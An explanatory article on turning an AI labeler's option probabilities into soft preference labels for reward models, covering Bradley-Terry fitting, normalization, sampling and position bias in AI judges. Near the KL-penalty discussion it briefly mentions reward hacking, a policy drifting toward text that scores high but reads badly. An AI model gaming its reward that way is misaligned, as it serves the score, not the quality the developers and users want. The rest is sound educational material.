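# Turning an AI labeler's judgments into soft preference labels

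## How a comparison between two responses becomes a reward

A soft preference label records a comparison between two responses to the same prompt by giving the probability that one is better, whereas an ordinary label names only the winner. Developers train language models on large collections of such comparisons to make their answers more helpful or less harmful. At first people made all the comparisons. In December 2022 the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which used a language model to make some of them. The method asked the model which response was better and used its probabilities for the two possible answers as the label.

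AI developers began training systems on comparisons because many goals are hard to write as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip but had no equation for a good one. They showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, asked which was better, and trained a second network to predict the answers. They then trained the robot to score well with that network, using about an hour of human time in total. Language models are now trained the same way, with written responses in place of clips. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does the comparing. Much of RLAIF's appeal is that it costs less. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts a single human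 comparison at a dollar or more in 2026 and an AI comparison at under a cent.

### The training pipeline

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The word "learning" may be one token or two ("learn" and "-ing"). *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so practitioners instead add the natural logarithms of the probabilities, called log-probabilities. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, and a token with probability 0.5 has a log-probability of -0.69. The model writes by drawing one token after another according to these probabilities, so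 the same prompt can produce different responses.

The pipeline begins with two responses to one prompt, and a labeler, either a person or a model, has to say which is better. In one of the worked examples that Bai and colleagues wrote for their labeling model, a user requests an outline of an essay on the fall of the Roman Empire, with each section numbered. Response A has an introduction, a middle part that lists four numbered causes, and a conclusion. Response B is a plain list of five numbered sections, from the political instability of the late empire to its shrinking tax base. The preferred response in the example is B, because it numbers its sections as the user asked.

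That label ranks only two outlines, while the model in training keeps writing new responses that nobody has compared. Bai and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning on about 1.28 million prompts, about four times the number of comparisons they had. Developers therefore first use the labeled pairs to train a preference model, a language model adapted to output a single score for any prompt and response. Many papers call it a reward model, because its score is the reward in the last step.

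In that last step a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, the model whose responses the developers want to improve. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the preference model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Most versions subtract a penalty from the score:

total reward = r - β · KL(policy, starting policy)

Here r is the preference model's score. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over the responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of a ratio, the policy's probability for a response divided by the starting model's. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that without this penalty a policy can drift toward text that scores high but reads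 badly, a failure known as reward hacking.

The penalty can be very light. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which constitutional AI builds on, Anthropic's researchers set its weight at 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty took less than a tenth of a point off the score, and the researchers suspected they could have dropped it. Bai and colleagues kept the same settings for constitutional AI. The preference model's scores made up nearly all of the reward in those runs, so little kept the policy from following them where they were wrong.

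### From labels to scores

The labels contain no scores, only comparisons. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the two:

P(A better than B) = σ(r_A - r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(-x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of three points gives 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues point out the similarity to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. One point of preference-model score equals about 174 Elo points.

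Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that each response has a true reward, that the judge perceives this reward plus some random error, and that the judge picks the response with the higher perceived reward. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side), the probability of picking A is σ(r_A - r_B). The judge is therefore more likely to pick the response with the lower true reward when the two true rewards are closer together.

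The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to every response for a prompt changes no prediction, so a score of 5 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to that prompt. The scores also keep the predictions consistent with one another. If A scores one point higher than B and B scores one point higher than C, then A scores two points higher than C, and the predicted probability that the labeler prefers A to C is 88 percent. No set of scores can match the judgments of a labeler who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

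To fit the scores, developers start the preference model from a pretrained language model and adjust it to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For a pair with label p, where p is the probability that A is better, the loss is

L = -[ p · ln σ(r_A - r_B) + (1 - p) · ln σ(r_B - r_A) ]

If p is 1, the second term is zero and the loss is -ln σ(r_A - r_B), the form given in most accounts of RLHF. The formula also works for any p between 0 and 1.

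Suppose the preference model scores the second Roman outline, B, one point above the first, A, and so predicts that B is better with probability 0.73. If the label gives B a probability of 1 (p = 0), the loss is 0.31. It falls to 0.05 if the lead grows to three points, and keeps falling slightly as the lead widens further. If the label instead gives B a probability of 0.7 (p = 0.3), the loss is 0.61 at a lead of one point and rises to 0.95 at three, because the model's predicted probability is then about 0.95, well above the label's 0.7. Lambert gives the general rule that cross-entropy is the sum of the label's own uncertainty, which training cannot change, and the divergence between label and prediction, which is zero when the two agree. With a label of 0.7, the loss is therefore lowest when the prediction is also 0.7, which corresponds to one particular reward gap between the responses.

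### Hard labels and soft labels

A hard label records a comparison as 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the other, while a soft label uses a probability p for one response and 1 - p for the other.

Human comparisons have mostly come as hard labels. Christiano and colleagues let people call a tie, which they recorded as one half for each clip, and threw out pairs that people could not compare. Their predictor also included a 10 percent chance that the person answered at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better. The predicted probability could therefore never pass 95 percent. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* used an interface that let crowdworkers say how strongly they preferred a response, but it dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest as binary and of equal weight. When the researchers judged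 a sample of pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63 percent of the time.

Training on hard labels can still work when labelers disagree. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) assumes that each pair has a true probability that A is preferred, and treats a binary label as a random draw with that probability. A soft label estimates the probability itself, for example from the votes of several people or from an AI model's score. Suppose A has a 70% chance of being preferred in each of ten pairs. One human judgment per pair will favor A about seven times. Because the loss is linear in the label p, these hard labels on average pull the preference model toward 0.7, as ten soft labels of 0.7 would, but with more noise.

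An AI labeler's hard labels behave differently if they come from rounding. If a model gives the better response a probability of 0.7 in each of the ten pairs, and a developer rounds each answer to the more likely option, the better response wins all ten. The preference model then learns to treat the outcome of such pairs as certain. More data does not help, because the rounding errs in the same direction every time. Soft labels preserve the uncertainty that disagreement among human labelers would otherwise show. Lee and colleagues chose soft labels for a related reason, which is that a pair such as 0.6 and 0.4 conveys more than a choice alone. They describe training a preference model on AI labels as a kind of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's judgments.

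### What constitutional AI changed

Constitutional AI kept the pipeline but replaced the human labelers who judged harm. It aimed to train a harmless assistant without their labels, one that would explain its objections to a bad request instead of simply refusing, as earlier models had. Bai and colleagues first had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers to provocative prompts, then trained a new model on the rewritten answers. The new model wrote the response pairs and was also the starting point for reinforcement learning, so that the preference model would learn from responses like those it would later score.

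The researchers kept 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labeled by crowdworkers, but took all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons from a feedback model, the language model they asked which of two responses was better. There was one harmlessness comparison for each provocative prompt; people had written 42,496 of the prompts and a model had generated the other 140,335. The feedback model therefore labeled 57 percent of the preference model's training data. The researchers could have mixed human labels into the harmlessness data too, but they left them out to see how well the technique did alone.

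People contributed 16 written principles (the "constitution") and some worked examples to the harmlessness labels. Each comparison used one principle drawn at random, such as one asking for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The feedback model saw the conversation, the principle and the two responses as options (A) and (B). The researchers rescaled its probabilities for the two options to sum to 1 and used the result as p in the cross-entropy loss. The human comparisons still had binary labels, so the preference model learned a single scale of scores from hard labels for helpfulness and soft labels for harmlessness. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) later applied the same steps to individual behavioral traits, again using the feedback model's normalized probabilities as targets.

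In the worked example, the feedback model describes the two Roman outlines as "roughly comparable in quality", finds neither harmful, and picks B on formatting alone. A probability of 0.6 or 0.7 for B would seem to record that judgment fairly. But the model's reasoning ends by naming option (B), and a model that has just written such a conclusion tends to put nearly all its probability on the option it named. The label might then be 0.99 for a near tie. Bai and colleagues met this problem whenever they let the model reason first, and they moved every such probability into the range from 40 to 60 percent. The problem has since become more pressing because, according to Lambert, developers now more commonly use a model that explains its reasoning and then selects an answer.

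It matters where p comes from and how much it depends on things unrelated to quality, such as which outline came first. It also matters whether p is calibrated, meaning that B really is the better response in about 70 of every 100 pairs labeled 0.7. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy with little bias, while AI preference data has little noise and a lot of bias. Averaging over more pairs will not remove that bias, which is a reason to check calibration. The size of p also affects training, even when p favors the right response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a label of 0.7 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.85 points and a label of 0.99 to a gap of 4.6, so labels from two labelers who agree on every winner can still train quite different models.

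## The multiple-choice question and the probability read from it

Bai and colleagues ended the prompt for their two-option question just before the answer, then read the probability the feedback model gave each option as the next piece of text. This way, the model did not have to write anything.

### The parts of the prompt

For the two Roman outlines, the prompt has the following form, with descriptions in brackets standing in for the longer texts:

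```
Consider the following conversation between a human and an assistant:
[the user's request for an essay outline with numbered sections]
[one of the 16 principles]
Options:
(A) [the outline with four numbered causes in its middle part]
(B) [the outline with five numbered sections]
The answer is:
```

The conversation may run over several messages, and the two options are candidate replies to the last one. The principle sets the standard for choosing between them. The last line, "The answer is:", is an unfinished sentence, which suits the pretrained model that Bai and colleagues used for these labels. That model had learned to continue text but was not trained to follow instructions, and the most natural continuation of the line is one of the two options.

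The researchers placed several worked examples in the same layout before this question, a technique called few-shot prompting. Each example had a prewritten conversation and pair of responses, along with its own randomly drawn principle. The examples that Bai and colleagues published come from the version of the prompt that asks for reasoning, and their verdicts stay the same whichever principle is drawn. In the Roman example, the verdict is option (B) even when the principle asks for the less toxic response, although neither outline is toxic. The model therefore learns the layout and a general sense of quality from the examples more than it learns to apply a particular principle.

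The prompt doesn't let the labeler declare a tie or reject both responses. In another published example, both responses give information that would help someone commit a serious crime, and the labeler chooses the one that calls the practice illegal. A label of 0.9 for that response would mean only that it is probably the less bad of the two.

### From log-probabilities to a label

Suppose the model gives (A) a probability of 0.27 and (B) a probability of 0.63, and spreads the remaining 0.10 over everything else it could write. The corresponding log-probabilities are a = -1.31 and b = -0.46. To turn them into a label, the developer converts them back into probabilities and divides each by their sum:

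p_B = e^b / (e^a + e^b) = 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70

The label for A is then 0.27 / 0.90, or 0.30. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by e^b gives p_B = σ(b - a), where σ is the sigmoid function also used to convert reward gaps into probabilities. The label therefore depends only on the difference between the two log-probabilities. That difference is 0.85 here, and it equals the log-odds of p_B.

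An answer such as "(B)" may be more than one token, depending on how the model splits text. If the opening bracket is a separate token, both answers begin with it. Its probability is then a factor in both the top and bottom of the fraction and cancels out, so the label depends on the probabilities of the letters.

Normalization discards the total probability of the two options. Suppose a second model gives (A) a probability of 0.003 and (B) 0.007, with the remaining 0.99 on other text. Its label for B is also 0.70. The low total may be harmless if the model was about to write "Option (B)" or a bare "B", since the developer can fix this by adding up the probabilities of all the forms of each answer. But the model may instead have been about to write "Both" or "Neither", or to start discussing the essay. The ratio of two tiny probabilities is then a poor guide to which outline is better. The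 label looks the same in all these cases, so a developer has reason to store the total with it and inspect the pairs where the total is low.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared ways of reading verdicts from AI judges. When a reply did not follow the requested format, they searched for the last position where the possible verdicts together held more than half of the total probability, and recorded a tie if there was none. For the second model, that rule could produce a label of 0.5 where plain normalization gives 0.7. When they wanted an immediate verdict from the smaller models, which they ran themselves, they avoided the problem by writing the start of the reply, for example "Rating A:", so that the verdict had to come next. The line "The answer is:" has the same purpose in the constitutional AI prompt.

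### Why the options carry letters

If a developer skipped the question and compared the probabilities a language model assigns to the responses themselves, the result would depend mostly on length. If the tokens have an average log-probability of -1, an outline of 80 tokens has a log-probability of -80 and one of 60 tokens has a log-probability of -60. After normalization, the shorter outline gets all but two billionths of the probability. An unusual word would also lower a response's probability, even if it was the right word.

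Having the model answer with a letter keeps the length and wording of the responses out of the probability calculation, because its answer is equally short whichever response it picks. Length and wording can still influence which one it picks, since a model may favor long responses. Wang and colleagues therefore instruct the judge to ignore length when comparing two responses.

Anthropic researchers tested the lettered format on questions with known answers a few months before the constitutional AI paper. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) give the example of a question about the first US president, with Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson as options (A) to (C). They argue that the options must appear in the prompt before the model chooses, because otherwise the probability of the right answer is split among different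 wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

BIG-bench, a large public collection of test tasks, lists answer options without letters by default, and the model has to write out its choice in full. Kadavath and colleagues found that their models' probabilities matched the models' actual success rates less closely in that format than when the options had letters. Bai and colleagues cite this work as their reason for expecting probabilities from a multiple-choice question to be fairly accurate, but that claim needs separate testing for preferences.

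Kadavath and colleagues also replaced the last option with "none of the above" in MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Accuracy fell sharply. Even their largest model chose the new option too rarely, and 20 worked examples did not help. A model can choose among concrete options by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge each one separately. A "neither" option in the constitutional AI prompt would probably have worked badly with models of that generation, so a near tie had to show up as a probability near 0.5.

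A model may favor the letter (A) or (B) regardless of which response it labels. Developers usually check for this by asking again with the two responses swapped.

### One principle per comparison

Bai and colleagues drew from 16 principles that vary in scope. Some are broad, such as choosing the most helpful, honest and harmless response. Others are narrower. One is to choose the more family-friendly response, and another is to choose the response that sounds most like Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi. Three include wording meant to discourage preachy, condescending, accusatory or overreactive responses, and the researchers found that such wording seemed to improve the trained model's behavior.

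The principle can change p considerably. Family-friendliness gives no reason to prefer either Roman outline, so under that principle the label should be close to 0.5. A principle that mentions helpfulness favors B because of its numbering.

The researchers call the random draw "ensembling", which usually means combining several judgments of the same case, but here each pair got only one judgment, under one principle. Suppose that for some pair, 12 of the 16 principles would give B a probability of 0.8 and the other four would give it 0.4. Averaging all 16 answers would produce a label of 0.7. A single random draw produces 0.8 three times out of four and 0.4 the rest of the time.

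Over many similar pairs, the two procedures produce the same result, because the random draws also average 0.7. The preference model receives the conversation and the response but not the principle, so it cannot learn the 16 standards separately and instead learns a blend of them.

Drawing one principle at random for each pair requires far fewer questions than averaging all 16, which would have taken 16 times as many, about 2.9 million. The random draw also adds noise, since a quarter of the labels in this example favor A. Each principle applied to about 11,400 comparisons, enough for the noise to average out on common types of request but perhaps not on rare ones.

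Bai and colleagues report that drawing from many principles made the preference model notably more robust than using one throughout, but they describe this as a qualitative impression and give no figures. They did measure the effect of the number of principles in the earlier stage, where the model criticized and rewrote its own answers. More principles made the rewritten answers more varied but did not raise harmlessness scores. Mixing principles can reduce the effect of quirks in any one wording, such as a wording that favors answers that sound like Gandhi. It does not correct a bias that the feedback model shows under every principle, and many of the 16 principles are nearly the same.

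### How instructions and examples affect the verdict

Lee and colleagues built their prompts from four parts: a preamble describing the task, optional worked examples, the text with the two responses to compare, and a short ending such as "Preferred Response=" for the labeler to complete. The responses are numbered instead of lettered, and the label comes from the normalized probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". They state the standard at the start, rather than after the conversation as Bai and colleagues do with their principle, and keep it the same for every comparison in a task.

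Their labeler was PaLM 2 Large, a Google model trained to follow instructions. They tested it on three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies and giving harmless replies. For each task they tried a short preamble, which does little more than ask which response is better, and a detailed one modeled on the instructions for human raters. The detailed preamble for summaries defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a paragraph each.

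The table shows how often the labeler picked the same winner as the human label when it gave its verdict without reasoning first.

| Preamble | Worked examples | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Short | 1 | 76.0% | 67.1% | 71.7% |
| Short | 2 | 75.7% | 66.8% | 72.1% |
| Detailed | 0 | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
| Detailed | 1 | 76.2% | 67.6% | 71.5% |
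| Detailed | 2 | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Detailed | 8 | 69.8% | not tested | not tested |

Many of the differences are too small to mean much. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons, so each figure has a standard error of roughly 0.8 percentage points. The gaps between rows are somewhat more reliable than that suggests, because the labeler judged the same comparisons with every prompt. The detailed preamble helped a little with summaries and made no consistent difference elsewhere.

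Worked examples did not help with summaries or helpfulness, and eight of them lowered the score on summaries by 7.6 points. To check whether they had chosen a bad example, Lee and colleagues ran the short summary prompt ten times, each with a different random example. The best run reached 76.1 percent, the same as with no example. They suggest that the model could already handle these two tasks and that the examples interfered.

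On harmlessness, two examples added 2.7 points to the short prompt. The prompt's wording may partly explain the gain. Its question is which response is more harmful, but it ends with "Preferred Response=", so a model without examples could easily take "preferred" to mean better. A developer who uses this wording must also flip the result, because a probability of 0.8 for response 1 means response 2 is probably the one to reward.

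The human labels limit what these percentages can show. Anthropic's crowdworkers labeled the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with them. For the summary data, human labelers agreed with each other 73 to 77 percent of the time according to an earlier estimate, about the same as the AI labeler's score. But Lee and colleagues kept only the summary pairs on which the human labeler was highly confident, and those are probably easier to judge.

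Agreement also doesn't reflect how far p is from 0.5. Lee and colleagues rounded each label to its more likely winner before comparing it with the human choice, so labels of 0.51 and 0.99 counted the same. A prompt could therefore score well on agreement and still produce poor soft labels. Adding examples to the prompt may affect agreement and the quality of the soft labels differently. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests on factual questions, a few examples made the probabilities more accurate.

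### The whole distribution and the top answer

Most people who use a model as a judge read only the text of its verdict. With the usual setting, that text is the judge's most probable answer, or the mode. Wang and colleagues compared the mode with the mean, which weights every possible answer by its probability. They tested GPT-4o (a large OpenAI model from 2024) and three small open models. Each judge scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, scored two responses together, and said which of two was better. The researchers ran each method with and without reasoning on two public collections of response pairs with known preferences, MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench. The mean picked the preferred response more often than the mode in 92 of the 120 cases.

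When the judge gives scores, much of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from ties. Suppose a judge gives response A a 60 percent chance of scoring 7 and a 40 percent chance of scoring 8, and gives response B a 60 percent chance of 7 and a 40 percent chance of 6. The most probable score is 7 for both, so comparing modes gives a tie, while the means are 7.4 and 6.6. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time without reasoning, the mode produced ties on 17 percent of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean was right in 72 percent of those. For Llama-3.1-8B, one of the small models, the figures were 35 percent and 69 percent.

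On a two-way question, the mode and the mean pick the same answer. If B has a probability of 0.7, it is both the most probable answer and the winner by the mean. The two methods could differ in Wang and colleagues' two-way tests only because each question was asked twice, with the responses swapped, and the methods combined the two answers differently. If B's probability is 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the modes disagree and the result is a tie. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.65, a win for B. Averaging first raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, answering without reasoning, from 58.9 to 68.6 percent on RewardBench. GPT-4o, which was already more accurate, rose only from 89.7 to 90.5 percent.

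The mean can also do worse. On the hardest part of RewardBench, using the mean lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 46.2 to 36.3 percent in the two-way test without reasoning. This scoring counts a tie as half right, so a judge that contradicts itself gets about 50 percent. Averaging shows which response the judge favors, and on these pairs Mistral-7B usually favored the wrong one.

The value of a soft label is clearer when the mean and the mode agree on the winner. In one test, Wang and colleagues let GPT-4o call a tie as well, and averaged its probabilities over both orders before taking the mean or the mode. When GPT-4o judged without reasoning, the mean was right 85.4 percent of the time on MT-Bench and the mode 85.2 percent. They also measured the squared difference between each prediction and the average human vote. It was 0.097 for the mean and 0.154 for the mode, which can only predict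 a win, a loss or a tie.

Their version of the mean, however, differs from the normalized probability because they divide by a term that grows with the spread of the distribution. This pulls predictions toward the middle. In a two-way question, a probability of 0.7 becomes about 0.60 and 0.99 becomes 0.91. The more probable answer stays the same, but the squared errors use these less extreme values.

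The researchers also varied how many answers the judge could give. With two options, the judge picks the better response. A third option allows a tie, and five options distinguish slightly better from much better. The results below are for the mean, without reasoning, and lower squared error is better.

| Judge | Options | RewardBench accuracy | MT-Bench accuracy | MT-Bench squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
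| GPT-4o | 2 | 90.5% | 85.9% | 0.101 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 90.4% | 85.4% | 0.097 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 89.5% | 85.8% | 0.087 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 68.6% | 76.5% | 0.135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 66.3% | 70.8% | 0.155 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 58.5% | 64.8% | 0.153 |

The two-way choice did best overall, and by a wide margin for the small model. The probabilities of two options can already express any degree of preference, and extra options make the question harder. The exception was GPT-4o's squared error on MT-Bench, which was lowest with five options. The human votes there include ties and disagreements, which may suit a scale with intermediate answers.

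On a long numerical scale, the probabilities also partly reflect the model's tendency to write round numbers. When GPT-4o scored responses from 1 to 99 after brief reasoning, it gave multiples of five an average probability of 0.036 each and the numbers next to them only 0.002 each.

A weak judge may do better scoring each response separately than comparing the two directly. Without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3 percent on RewardBench when it scored each response separately and the researchers compared the mean scores, versus 68.6 percent when it was asked to choose between the two. Wang and colleagues recommend direct comparison for large judges and separate scores for small ones. Some developers use such scores directly as the reward.

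None of these tests involved training a model on the labels, but Bai and colleagues did train one. When the feedback model answered without reasoning, they got much better results from the normalized probabilities than from hard labels, though they give no figures for the comparison.

### When the log-probabilities are hidden

A developer who labels with another company's model may receive only its text. If the provider also returns log-probabilities for just the few most likely tokens, these are often enough, because both options should be among them after a well-built prompt. If one option is missing, its probability is at most that of the least likely token shown, which limits how close the comparison could have been.

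If the model returns only text, the developer can estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. This works only at a temperature of 1, where the model samples answers according to its own probabilities. Other temperatures sharpen or flatten the distribution before each draw. At 0.5, the log-odds double, so an option with a probability of 0.7 comes up 84 percent of the time, and at 0 the model always gives its most probable answer. Discarding replies that name neither option has the same effect as normalizing the two options' probabilities.

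Kadavath and colleagues used this kind of counting when they trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. They drew 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labeled as known and 10 labeled as unknown. With cross-entropy, those 30 hard labels give the same total loss as 30 copies of the question with a soft label of 2/3. Because the labels were noisy, the researchers used unusually large batches of 7,680 examples.

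If the true probability is p, the standard error of an estimate from n answers is the square root of p(1 - p)/n. When p is 0.7, the standard error is 0.14 with 10 answers, 0.08 with 30 and 0.05 with 100. Counting works less well near the extremes. When p is 0.99, there is a 74 percent chance that all 30 answers will agree, giving an estimate of 1, which corresponds to an infinite reward gap. A standard remedy is to add one imaginary answer for each option, which turns 30 out of 30 into 31 out of 32, or 0.97.

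Asking thirty questions per pair may cost too much, but even one can be useful at a temperature of 1, because the answer is then a random draw whose noise averages out over many pairs. At a temperature of 0, the answer gives a rounded label, and the rounding error does not average out. A developer with several principles can also ask the question once under each principle. With 16 principles, the share of answers that name B estimates the average probability across them, with a standard error of at most about 0.12 when that average is 0.7. The developer can instead ask the model to state its probability in words, but that number comes from a different process and may not match the probability behind the model's answers.

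## Bias from the order of the two responses

A feedback model's probabilities can change when the order of the two responses is swapped. Suppose a developer asks about responses X and Y twice, first with X as option (A) and then with X as option (B), and records X's probability each time. A model that judged only content would give X the same probability both times. A difference between the two probabilities is called position bias. Swapping the responses changes both X's letter and its position, so this test cannot distinguish a preference for the letter (A) from a preference for the first response.

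A simple model adds a constant b to the log-odds of whichever response comes first:

log-odds of X when X comes first = d + b

log-odds of X when X comes second = d - b

Here d is the labeler's preference for X apart from order. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to combine conflicting human and AI judgments, and proves that asking in both orders recovers both d, which is half the sum of the two log-odds, and b, which is half the difference. Asking in one order gives only d + b, so a strong preference looks the same as a strong bias.

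Suppose the labeler gives X a probability of 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and -0.85, so their average, d, is 0.68, and half their difference, b, is 1.52. Converting d back to a probability gives 0.66, whereas averaging the original probabilities gives 0.60.

The labeler picks the same position in both orders whenever b is larger than d in absolute value. With b at 1.52, this happens whenever the preference without position bias lies between 0.18 and 0.82. The model therefore predicts that swapping the order will change which response the labeler prefers more often on close pairs. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) also describes position bias as strongest when the responses are close in quality.

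### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

Both averages always pick the same winner, because each favors X exactly when X's probability in one order exceeds Y's in the other, but they differ in how strong a preference they record. If the bias is constant on the log-odds scale, averaging log-odds removes it exactly, while averaging probabilities always gives a result closer to 0.5. The difference is negligible when the bias is small. For the preference of 0.66 above, averaging probabilities gives 0.65 when b is 0.5, but 0.51 when b is 4.7.

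Lee and colleagues averaged probabilities. One reason to accept the weaker label this produces is that small changes in a probability near 0 or 1 change its log-odds a lot. If X gets a probability of 0.999 when it is first and 0.007 when it is second, averaging the log-odds gives 0.73. If the first probability is 0.99 instead, the result is 0.46, which favors Y. The average probability only changes from 0.503 to 0.499.

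The constant-bias assumption may also be wrong. It allows b to differ from pair to pair, but requires it to have the same size in both orders of one pair. Two answers cannot test this, since for any two numbers there is a d and b that fit them. Suppose the labeler instead picks whichever response comes first 60 percent of the time, regardless of content, and otherwise prefers X with probability 0.75. It would then choose X with probability 0.9 when X comes first and 0.3 when X comes second, as in the example. The same two answers could therefore reflect a preference of 0.66 or 0.75, depending on how the bias works.

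Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of labeler queries. Another option is to ask once per pair, with the order chosen at random. In the example, half of such pairs would get 0.9 and half 0.3. On average, these labels pull the preference model toward 0.60, as averaged probabilities would, but with more noise. If one model's responses always came first instead, the bias would consistently reward or penalize that model's style.

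Developers may also be able to ask for a second judgment, with the responses swapped, only where it is needed. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, can predict from one order whether swapping the responses will change the verdict. For all four judges tested, the probe did better than predictions made without the activations.

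### How often verdicts change

Lee and colleagues showed pairs of summaries in both orders to three sizes of PaLM 2, using a prompt that asked for reasoning first. The largest model picked the same position both times in 18 percent of pairs, the middle one in 21 percent and the smallest in 56 percent. In those cases, the largest model picked the first position 94 percent of the time, while the middle one picked the second 91 percent of the time and the smallest picked the second 99 percent of the time.

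Some reversals would occur without any position bias. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reran identical prompts ten times with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 as judges, and found average flip rates of about 3 percent per item for one judge and 6 to 8 percent for the other. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) explains that if a judge picks its preferred response with probability p each time, independently of order, its two choices will differ with probability 2p(1 - p), which is never more than half. The smallest PaLM 2 model exceeded that limit. Random noise would also split the reversals evenly between those favoring the first position and those favoring the second. The largest model had a reversal rate of only 18 percent, but its split was lopsided, which points to position bias.

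*Who Judges Matters* found a more extreme case in Gemma, a Google model. Assuming its choices depended only on position, Gemma picked the first response about 88 percent of the time. A judge that did this would contradict itself on about 79 percent of pairs when their order was swapped.

The favored position can depend on the layout of the prompt. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models summarize 200 science articles. They held each summary to about a tenth of its article's length, because judges had favored longer ones. Four judges compared 1,200 pairs of summaries under two layouts, one with the article before the summaries and one with it after them. Under each layout, they saw every pair in both orders. The table shows how often each judge picked the same position in both orders.

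| Judge | Article's place | First position twice | Second position twice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Before | 52.3% | 1.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | After | 7.2% | 25.5% | 32.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Before | 10.7% | 17.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | After | 10.2% | 35.8% | 45.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Before | 15.4% | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | After | 8.4% | 40.2% | 48.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Before | 19.3% | 5.9% | 25.2% |
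| GPT-OSS-120b | After | 11.3% | 12.3% | 23.7% |

In seven of the eight rows, the judge more often favored the summary next to the article, which is the first summary when the article comes before both summaries and the second when it comes after. A value of b measured with one prompt may therefore have the wrong sign for another prompt.

It may not carry over to another task either. GPT-4o-mini favored the second summary in both of these layouts, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that it mostly favored the first response on 21 of 29 questions. Zhang and colleagues also used summaries and found a preference for the second position. On the scale used here, their estimate of b for GPT-4o-mini is about -1.1, which would give the second of two equally good summaries a probability of 0.76. Their estimate was about -0.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, not clearly different from zero, and -4.7 for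 Claude Haiku 4.5, which would give the second summary a probability of 0.99. Haiku picked the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first in both orders on one. Zhang and colleagues inferred these values from written verdicts, not from log-probabilities, so they are only a rough guide to the bias in a soft label.

Order can affect stronger recent models much less when one response is clearly better. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 18 judges on pairs with known answers from two benchmarks, RewardBench and JudgeBench. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 6.1 percent of pairs in one set and 9.7 percent in the other. But 18 of the 111 reversals counted had a confidence above 0.9, so high confidence in one order did not rule out a reversal.

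Averaging over the two orders barely changed Sonnet 5's accuracy, from 90.7 to 90.8 percent, but it improved the Brier score (the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome) from 0.141 to 0.129. Only Gemini 3 Flash, of the 18 judges, gained significantly in accuracy, by 6.1 points on JudgeBench. For most of these judges, then, averaging is useful more for improving the probabilities than for picking the better response more often.

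Judges' verdicts still change with the order on subtler comparisons. *mimeo* (2026), which tests whether experts' public writings can improve AI agents, found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra Pro gave matching verdicts in the two orders on only 54 to 88 percent of pairs. These judges could also call a tie, and a change from a win to a tie counted as a mismatch, so the figures are not directly comparable with flip rates for judges that must pick a winner.

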